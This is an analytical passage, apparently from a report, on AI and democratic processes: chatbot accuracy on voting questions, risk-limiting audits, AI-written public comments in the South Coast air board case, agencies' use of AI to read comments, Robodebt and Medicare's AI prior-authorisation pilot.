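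The US federal government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, set up their own election units. Ahmed thinks it is too early to say whether the safeguards worked in 2026, partly because researchers depend on social media companies for data.

### Deepfake laws and free speech

About 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, though not all require disclaimers. There is no federal rule. In a poll cited by the Wesleyan researchers, 78% of registered voters favoured a ban on AI content that makes deceptive claims about candidates.

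Courts have been less receptive. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws that had been challenged by plaintiffs including the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris. One law prohibited certain deceptive election content, and the judge found that it violated the right to free speech. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content, and this requirement conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

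Laws against fabricated political media are hard to draft without restricting free speech, because political satire has always attributed invented words to politicians. A law that covered the Talarico video might also cover a comedian's impression of him. Disclosure rules restrict speech less than bans do, but a disclaimer large enough to be effective can spoil a joke. None of these laws is likely to deter a foreign operator whom the state cannot identify or arrest.

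A narrower law against knowingly deceiving people about when, where or whether they can vote would probably be easier to defend. It would apply equally to a cloned voice, a hired actor and a printed leaflet, and judges would not have to decide whether a caricature of a candidate was fair. Prosecutors may still fail to convince a jury, as Kramer's acquittal shows, and a conviction months after the election would not restore lost votes.

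## Can AI disrupt the running and counting of an election?

Officials have to register voters, tell them how to vote, handle and count the ballots, and certify the result. AI can easily strain registration and voter information, because both depend on text and staff time. A law against knowingly deceiving people about when or where to vote would not cover a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong by accident, or help a county whose staff are too busy answering letters to update the voter list. The count is better protected where people vote on paper, because officials can check it by hand.

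### Registration lists and records requests

Voter lists always contain mistakes, because people move or die and clerks mistype names. An interview from the Georgetown McCourt School calls data entry errors very common and warns that using AI to search the lists for dead people or non-citizens can harm voters.

Suppose 500 of the million people on a voter list are ineligible, and a program classifies 99% of both eligible and ineligible people correctly. It flags 495 ineligible people, but also almost 10,000 eligible ones, so about 95% of the people it flags are eligible to vote. If the election office removed every flagged person who didn't answer a letter, it could remove far more eligible voters than ineligible ones.

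Outsiders can run similar programs where the law lets residents challenge one another's registrations. Suppose someone files 4,000 challenges three weeks before an election, all based on mismatched addresses. If each takes a clerk 20 minutes, the office needs about 1,330 hours, or eleven people working full time until election day. It cannot answer them in bulk because each concerns a different voter. Legislators could require evidence about the individual voter beyond a database match, which would discourage mass challenges without preventing well-founded ones.

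Public-records requests can take up just as much time, as Maricopa County learned from activists' requests after the 2020 election. AI could make a similar campaign harder to handle by giving every request its own wording and a slightly different scope, so staff could not treat them as duplicates. An office can reduce the work by publishing the records people ask for most. A legislature could also suspend the deadline for replies in the weeks around an election, though this would delay journalists investigating a real fault.

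### Wrong answers about how to vote

In AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024), election officials and AI experts rated more than half of five models' answers about voting as inaccurate. Newer models do better but still make mistakes that could cause someone to lose their vote.

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models about voting in ten states in June 2026. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions were inaccurate or incomplete. Most of these were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, while 12% of all answers were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for election day. Across all models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from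 71% in English to 55% in Spanish.

The same models were much better at rejecting rumours. When the researchers asked leading questions containing false or misleading claims, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. Widely debunked stories about voting machines are probably easier for a model to handle than a rule that one state recently changed. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the error rates they found may be higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through a programming interface, which may lack safeguards found in the public versions.

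Chatbots still commonly made errors about voting just before the midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an October test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers to these questions, Microsoft's Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through the programming interface. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from the interface with those from the website and found similar results.

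Other tests have produced very different figures. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February 2026. The error rates had been 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models.

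The tests measured different things. States United asked a fixed set of questions about three states, and many of Google's later responses were only lists of links. Forum AI also counted mistakes about candidates, such as a job that a congressman had never held. None of these figures is therefore the chance that a particular answer to a voter is wrong. The tests also did not follow real voters, so they cannot show how many people missed a vote because of a chatbot.

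Some errors matter more than others. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the deadline for requesting a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Someone who relied on that answer might still have been able to vote in person, unless they wanted a mail ballot because they would be away.

A link to the official website would let voters check a chatbot's answer, but States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4% of its responses. The figure was 88.2% for questions about polling places, which ChatGPT could not usefully answer without the voter's address. Developers could also have chatbots refer voters to the state election site whenever they ask about a deadline or an identity document.

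Election offices can also use AI to answer voters' questions. *AI Voter Help Hub* (Chatfield, 2026) proposes using AI chat and a set of frequently asked questions to help call-centre staff and seasonal workers in Marion County, Indiana. Having a trained person relay the AI's answers is safer than replacing the telephone line with AI, if that person has time to check the answers against current rules.

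### Chatbots that suggest candidates

Many voters also want help choosing a candidate. NPR reporters, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative, asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list that matched their stated views, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates.

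These lists can be harmless. A voter who asks which candidates most strongly support abortion rights has already chosen what matters to them, and the answer may be accurate. The danger is greater when the chatbot weighs several issues itself or leaves out a party. In a preliminary study of Hungary's 2026 election, Liberties, a European civil liberties group, found that chatbots rarely mentioned the Tisza Party, even when given beliefs that matched its positions, and presented their conclusions with unwarranted confidence.

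Voting advice websites had similar problems before chatbots. They ask voters and candidates the same policy questions and recommend the closest match. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reports that, in research using data from the Swiss site Smartvote, seemingly small choices about questions, weights and the measure of similarity could substantially change the site's recommendations. A website can at least publish its questions and formula for others to test, but a chatbot may weigh issues differently from one conversation to the next, which makes bias harder to find.

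### A count that does not depend on trusting software

Once people have voted, AI has fewer ways to interfere. Many election offices already use algorithms to compare the signatures on mail ballots with those on file, and the Brennan Center warns that these systems, like human checkers, can be biased. An office can limit the harm by having a person review every rejection and by giving the voter time to correct it.

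Election offices also have to keep intruders out of voter databases and counting machines. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists support for cyber defenders among the company's aims, but a company's plans are weak evidence of how serious the threat is. A county cannot easily tell whether its software has a flaw that an AI system could find before its own staff do, but it can plan for that possibility. For example, if someone corrupts the voter database, poll workers with a printed copy can still see who is registered.

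*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) turns this kind of planning into a requirement for the count. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The requirement covers both honest programming mistakes and deliberate attacks, whether or not AI helped to cause them.

A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this requirement, because officials have nothing independent to compare with the stored votes. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them can meet it. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again. For instance, a machine may print a paper record for the voter to check. Officials can correct the result by recounting these records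 if the law recognises them as official ballots. Otherwise, they may discover that the result is wrong and still have to rerun the election.

Testing voting machines beforehand helps but is not enough. Rivest and Wack describe a voting system that could hold only 3,000 votes, though officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. An ordinary test with a few hundred votes would not have revealed the fault.

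Software independence depends on the whole institution as much as on its machines. Voters have to check their ballots, officials have to store them securely, and someone has to compare the paper with the reported result. If these checks are too difficult to carry out, the system depends on its software again. The protection is also weaker for blind voters, who may need software to read their ballots back to them.

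### How a risk-limiting audit works

Officials can check a reported result against paper ballots without recounting all of them. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample provides strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot, and the full count replaces the reported result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a 5% limit, an audit of a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count.

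*BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, describes the best-known version, a ballot-polling audit, in which officials look only at the paper and do not need the machine's reading of each ballot. In a two-candidate race, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1 + m for each ballot they draw for the reported winner and by 1 − m for each ballot for the loser, where m is the reported margin (the winner's share of the vote minus the loser's). They stop when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit. For a limit of 5%, they stop at 20.

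To see why this limits the risk, suppose the election was a tie. Half the ballots raise the score and half lower it by the same proportion, so on average it stays at 1. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller.

If the reported margin is correct, the logarithm of the score rises by about m²/2 per ballot on average. It has to reach ln(1/α), so the expected number of ballots, n, is approximately:

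n = 2 ln(1/α) / m²

*ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017) gives the same formula. At a 5% risk limit, 2 ln(20) is about 5.99, so a ten-point margin (m = 0.10) requires about 600 ballots and a two-point margin (m = 0.02) about 15,000. A more exact formula in *RAIRE* (2019) gives 608 and 15,027. These are averages, so an unlucky sample can require many more ballots.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots officials must check, but the total number cast hardly matters in a large election. Lindeman and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California by checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots, at a 10% risk limit. In a town with 20,000 ballots and a two-point margin, it would be simpler to count them all.

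Auditing a close race requires far fewer ballots if the machine records how it read each ballot and officials can find the matching paper and compare the two. At a 10% risk limit and a two-point margin, this comparison method needs about 240 ballots if it finds no discrepancies, while the ballot-polling formula gives about 11,500.

### Audits in practice

Some American election offices have used these audits in real contests. Rhode Island's Board of Elections ran one using a method described in *PROVIDENCE* (2022) that lets officials draw ballots in rounds instead of one at a time. Kalamazoo, Michigan, ran a pilot in 2018. Stark reports that Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300. Georgia's audit shows that a statewide audit is possible, but these examples do not show how many states run one routinely.

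The law and the equipment both affect where officials can adopt risk-limiting audits. As of 2012, California required counties to hand-count the ballots from 1% of precincts. A fixed percentage does not set a risk limit, because it can be far more than necessary in a landslide and far too little in a close race. Verified Voting, a nonprofit that studies election technology, points out that software errors on paperless machines could change the outcome without being detected. A county with those machines would have to replace them before it could run such an audit.

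The timing of an audit also matters for certification. In the few days before the legal deadline, officials may receive more machine-written fraud allegations than they can investigate. An audit that finishes before certification gives them direct evidence about the count, regardless of the allegations. If it finishes later, an official who is reluctant to certify can more easily delay.

### What a correct count leaves unprotected

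A risk-limiting audit can check a reported result only against the ballots in storage. If someone has added, removed or altered ballots, the sample will reflect the change. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check the ballots' chain of custody as well, and warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that the ballots were kept secure.

An audit also does not reveal who should have voted but could not. If an office wrongly removes 2,000 people from the register, or a false notice sends them to the wrong polling place, they cast no ballots to audit. The audit would confirm the winner among those who did vote. To find the missing voters, an office would need other evidence, such as complaints, rejected registrations and the number of people turned away at the polls.

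The loser's supporters may still not believe an accurate result. Officials can make it easier to believe by letting observers from every party watch them choose the random sample for the audit and read the ballots. Observers can check the arithmetic of a simple audit by hand. But a voter who thinks officials swapped the ballots before the audit will want to see who had access to the boxes, which a larger sample would not show.

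## What happens to public comment on regulations when text is cheap?

During a public comment period, anyone can write to an agency about a draft regulation, but the number of letters on each side does not decide the outcome. In an election, each voter has one ballot, so officials can check the result by counting.

In US federal law, comments are meant to give the agency information it may lack and to expose weaknesses in a rule before it takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act calls for "data, views, or arguments", as Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOCKET*, a study of ten years of federal comments. The dry cleaner's warning about corrosion in the earlier example is the kind of significant issue an agency must answer even if nobody else raises it. Ten thousand people who write only "I oppose this rule" give the agency at most one point to answer.

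The number of comments can still matter. The Act lets people submit views as well as data, and the legal scholar Nina Mendelson argues that agencies should take ordinary people's comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how agencies respond to comments. Some studies found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, while others found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

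### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters that had taken nearly two years to prepare. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have encouraged manufacturers to raise electric heat pumps to 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a $50 to $500 fee for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

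Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) revealed that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign against the rules. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database.

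Some of the emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the messages, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said it had too few replies to draw conclusions about the whole batch.

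Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten. He also denied that AI had written the letters, although CiviClick offers AI writing tools to its clients. He would not explain how the company had produced the messages or found the people who supposedly sent them, citing confidentiality agreements.

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. State legislators joined them in March, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported around mid-March that nobody had opened a formal investigation, and an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), still called for one in April. No prosecutor appears to have announced one since. The legislature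 passed SB 1159, a law against using AI to impersonate commenters, which the governor had signed by the end of September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

### AI, false names and influence

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of an early version of the newspaper's report, claims in its headline that AI-written comments helped defeat the rules. That claim assumes both that AI wrote the emails and that they changed the vote. Whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them is a separate question.

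Nobody outside CiviClick has shown that AI wrote the emails. The company's advertising makes it plausible that AI did, and nobody can check the company's denial because it won't describe its methods. A campaign could also have done all this with a mailing list and a few templates.

There is better evidence that some of the names were false, because three people said so, but it does not show how many. The number could be anywhere from 3 of the 172 (1.7%), if everyone who failed to reply had really sent a message, to 170 (98.8%), if none of them had. The opinion article is accurate when it says that "a majority of respondents" denied writing, but that majority was three people out of five. Those five may also be unusual, since someone who is alarmed to learn of a letter in their name has more reason to reply.

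Similar complaints elsewhere make an innocent explanation somewhat less likely. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written emails sent in their names through another platform, Speak4. The business group behind that campaign also denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails.

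The emails' effect on the vote is the hardest thing to establish. Unnamed agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly affected it, and Klink, who had a commercial reason to say so, said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". The emails could have decided the vote, because the rules would have passed if two members had switched sides.

Those members were under other pressures too. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost, which one board member also gave as the reason for voting no. The South Coast AQMD's *Comment Letters* page lists more than 800 letters of opposition, as well as submissions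 from cities, manufacturers and environmental groups. Some of those letters may have come from the same campaign, but many named organisations had plainly taken their own positions.

The number of emails may have been more persuasive because the board includes elected officials. They may treat 20,000 emails as a sign of what voters want and how strongly they feel, even though a comment period is not legally a poll.

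### Twenty-five million comments before ChatGPT

Huge volumes of comments and false authorship both predate language models. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked in 2017 for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, it received about 25 million. Many came from mass campaigns, in which an organiser supplies a text and people submit it with few or no changes. Spangher and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cassandra Handan-Nader that documented large-scale inauthentic participation.

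The FCC's response cited individual comments by their identification numbers, which is unusual. Handan-Nader used those citations to recover about 1,200 links between comments and the agency's answers. Spangher and colleagues later found about nine times as many additional links, partly because agencies often answer a whole group of commenters at once. Even so, the agency addressed only a tiny fraction of the comments in its written reasoning.

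Agencies can cope with copied letters because software can group comments that share most of their wording, and an official can read one from each group. As with records requests, AI can defeat this by varying the wording. Officials might then mistake a campaign for independent letters, or miss a new fact in one letter because the rest seem so alike. Spangher and colleagues warn that as models get better at imitating the style of public comments, more generated text could get past existing filters.

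### How often comments change a rule

Many scholars have believed that comment periods mostly produce noise. Spangher and colleagues tested this by measuring the influence of comments on rules. They collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. They used language models to split the rules into individual requirements, the comments into claims, and the agencies' explanations into responses. They then matched each claim to the requirement it addressed, any agency response, and any change in the final rule.

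When a comment addressed a requirement that the agency later changed, the agency adopted the comment's wording in 10.8% of cases. In another 11.8%, it adopted the substance in its own words. For comments matched to requirements that the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a small sample of cases that the model had classified as direct borrowing. Correcting for false positives would reduce the direct borrowing rates to about 9% and 21%, although the model may also have missed some real cases.

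These percentages cover only requirements that the agency altered or added, so they do not measure a commenter's chance of changing a rule. Among the rules for which Spangher and colleagues could compare both versions, agencies kept about 80,000 requirements as they were, modified about 12,000 and dropped about 70,000. Shared wording also does not prove that the comment caused the change, since the agency may already have planned it or heard the same suggestion in a meeting.

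An agency's reply to a comment is weaker evidence that the comment had influence than the agency's borrowing of its wording. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies disagreed with 35% of the comments they answered, about as many as they accepted fully or in part.

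In the same data, the comments look better than the complaint about noise would suggest. About 30% contained specialised material, such as discussion of a particular provision or a citation to a statute. Even among comments from individuals, nearly one in ten was technical. People also tended to focus on particular requirements. Half of the requirements that drew any comment received no more than two comments.

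However, Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and analysed only one from each group. The net neutrality proceeding alone accounts for more than half of the 42.3 million comments. An official who opened comments at random would therefore see a lot of campaign text, while one who read each distinct comment once would find specialised knowledge in almost a third of them. The belief about noise fairly describes the comments as a whole, but it would be a bad reason to stop reading them.

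### Whose arguments do language models make?

People who cannot afford a lawyer or lobbyist could use AI to write better comments. Whether this broadens the debate depends partly on what the model contributes. Spangher and colleagues gave five models the text of proposed rules from 558 proceedings, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with the comments people had submitted.

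The models imitated commenters' style and framing much better than their claims. Between 65% and 82% of the models' stylistic features and ways of framing an argument matched those of a real comment on the same rule, compared with 18% to 30% of their claims. The models also wrote a little about almost every requirement, whereas people concentrated on a few.

When a model and a person addressed the same point, the researchers recorded whether the two took the same side. The table shows which group of commenters each model agreed with most and least often.

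| Model | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |

The models mostly produced claims that government and industry commenters make, and rarely those of unions, advocacy groups or individuals. Three-quarters of unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Procedure was the subject of 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims, compared with 16% of human claims. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5 mini's claims drew on experience, compared with 6% of human claims. The models rarely opposed a rule outright.

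Human commenters also tended to side against unions, though less often than the models did. The gap between groups was smallest for GPT-5, the most capable model in the test, so newer models may be more balanced.

Telling a model to write as a union representative changed the position it took more than the arguments it made. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other comments helped more, raising the share of its claims that matched a claim in a real comment from 18% to 25%. That is encouraging for a warehouse worker who tells a chatbot how a colleague was hurt, although the experiment did not test this because the models had no commenter to learn from. The risk is greater for someone who types only "write a comment on this rule for me" and sends whatever comes back.

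### When agencies read comments with AI

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The projects they cite include the Office of Head Start's analysis of comments on one of its own proposals and a national laboratory's test of AI tools for environmental reviews.

A summary of the most common themes can easily leave out the most useful comments. If half of the requirements that attract comments draw only one or two, a flaw that only one person noticed will never be a common theme. Spangher and colleagues also worry about the models' preferences, because a model that summarises a hundred thousand comments in procedural terms will tell an agency only what a typical lawyer would have said. They infer this from what models write when asked for their own comments, and did not test summaries directly.

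Simple filters can be just as selective. Tran and colleagues excluded submissions shorter than two pages from their study of comments on AI policy, because they wanted the ones most likely to cite evidence. This removed 10,452 of 13,698 comments, and about 80% of those removed came from individuals. The filter suited their research, but an agency that used it would mostly stop hearing from individuals.

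Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). These systems would also screen out comments from people who used AI to improve their English. Such screening also fits poorly with the legal purpose of comments, because a calculation error in a draft rule is still an error regardless of who or what points it out. Authorship matters more when a comment's value depends on the person, as when someone claims to live beside a factory the rule covers.

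Spangher and colleagues give no error rates for the agencies' own tools, but they did test their research software. When checked against the FCC's citations, it found 88% of the known links between comments and responses. One component determined whether two passages concerned the same point. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, and below 0.1 for six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. The six had very few correct matches to test against, so their scores are unreliable, and a later step checked many of the component's results. Still, an agency cannot assume that a tool that worked elsewhere will work on its own comments.

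Tran and colleagues tested their model on a different reading task. It found 90% of the sentences in which commenters cited evidence, but only 65% of the commenters' affiliations. An agency that used a similar tool to separate companies from private citizens could be misled about who had commented.

An agency can test its tool by having staff read a random sample of the comments that the tool marked as adding nothing new. Suppose there are 80,000 of these, and staff read 300 without finding a point that the tool missed. If a share p of the comments contained such a point, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Staff could then be fairly confident that the tool had missed a point in fewer than 1% of the comments. But that could still be almost 800 comments, possibly including the dry cleaner's.

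## How can decisions that agencies make with AI stay open to challenge?

If an agency's software misses the dry cleaner's comment, she can still challenge the final rule in court, because the agency has to publish its reasons. Agencies also make millions of decisions about individuals, such as whether a family gets a benefit or whether public insurance will pay for an injection. People can usually appeal these decisions, but how well an appeal works depends on what the appeal body can find out about the decision.

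### Why a right of appeal can fail

An appeal body reviewing a refusal needs to know what information the agency relied on, which rule it applied, and why it thought the rule fitted the facts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI makes all three harder to establish. As noted earlier, a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and trade secrecy can keep its details from the appeal body. A caseworker can also make up reasons for a hunch, but a tribunal can question the caseworker under oath.

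When an agency makes many decisions, appeals can also leave thousands of errors uncorrected. Suppose it decides a million claims a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them. If one in twenty of those 20,000 people appeals, and the appeal body gets every case right, 19,000 wrongful refusals still stand. Human caseworkers could make as many mistakes, but a program tends to repeat the same one, so a single successful appeal could reveal thousands of similar errors if somebody looks for them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that agencies can simply automate the checking, because someone would still have to understand and trust the system that did it.

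### Australia's Robodebt scheme

An agency can cause this kind of disaster without AI. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a simple calculation to accuse welfare recipients of being overpaid. Benefits depended on people's income in each fortnight, but tax office records showed only their annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

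A student might earn $13,000 in the first half of the tax year, lose her job, and then claim benefits, truthfully reporting no income while on them. Robodebt would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at $500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income and to owe money. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

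When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The commission's report describes how one safeguard after another failed. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal went to cabinet without that warning. Members of the appeals tribunal later overturned individual debts for the same reason. The government did not appeal those rulings to the tribunal's upper level, which publishes its decisions, so most other recipients never heard of them. When the ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials misled the office about the legal advice. The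 government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, the same month it conceded in court that one woman's debt was unlawful.

People who appealed could win, and the tribunal understood the law correctly, but nobody made the department apply the rulings to other people in the same position. The Dutch municipality that used Avola, the welfare program described earlier, may have a similar weakness. It did not track the program's error rate, and it may handle complaints one at a time without looking for patterns.

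### Language models in US agencies

Some agencies now use language models for work that affects people's rights. In January 2026, ProPublica's *Government by AI?* reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff he wanted rules that were "good enough". A court can still strike down a badly reasoned rule, but a model can write fluent answers to objections that no official has considered, which would make the published reasons a less reliable guide to what the agency thought.

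ProPublica examined the code of an AI tool that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used in 2025 to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued some $35,000 contracts at $34 million. Staff were supposed to review its list. They could correct a wrong value by checking it, but they were less likely to notice a reason to keep a contract if that reason was in the part the model had not read.

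### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

A six-year pilot called WISeR offers much better evidence. It is part of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced prior authorisation in six states for procedures such as steroid injections for back pain. Prior authorisation means that an insurer approves a treatment before the doctor gives it, which traditional Medicare has rarely required. Private companies assess the requests with AI, and a licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse one.

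Doctors can skip prior authorisation, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Either way, the regional contractors that pay Medicare claims must follow the company's decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, therefore concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the pilot effectively transfers decision-making authority to the companies. The health department had argued that the pilot did not change the payment criteria. GAO replied that a new decision-maker, with new methods and a new form of pay, could still change the outcome, and that the department should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect.

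The way CMS pays the companies has attracted the most criticism. It pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, at a rate adjusted for quality. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that is suing CMS for records, a low quality score reduces the rate by only 5% to 10%. A company also earns nothing for a refusal that a patient gets reversed on appeal. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is available only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. Before that, the provider can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If a hospital will not risk doing the procedure unpaid, the patient cannot appeal, and nobody outside the company reviews the refusal.

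Schneier and Sanders note that the government could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment as fast as possible. The companies' incentive to refuse treatment comes from the contract and would exist even if they used people instead of AI.

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS sent warnings or formal questions to four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters, and in Washington some letters were blank or incomplete. Patients can hardly contest a decision that never arrives or gives no reason. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona company blamed technical problems that it said had not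 affected clinical reviews.

EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, but that figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that reviewers in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after further review, so more than half of the requests initially refused were later approved. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes, and others may have been due to missing paperwork that the doctor then supplied.

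The best evaluation so far compares the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), use of steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%. Use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. But the evaluation does not show whether patients lost wasteful treatment or treatment they needed. The comparison states also had no equivalent review by people, so the evaluation cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval.

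CMS could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. Congress may end the pilot first. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering its repeal, but the law that funds it expires on 11 December.

### Does a clinician's signature protect patients?

Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that a busy clinician will resist automation bias, and experimental evidence supports their concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

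Officials do not always defer to algorithms, however. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. This pattern did not recur among 1,345 civil servants tested after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful. The Wisconsin judges described earlier also departed from the risk score fairly often.

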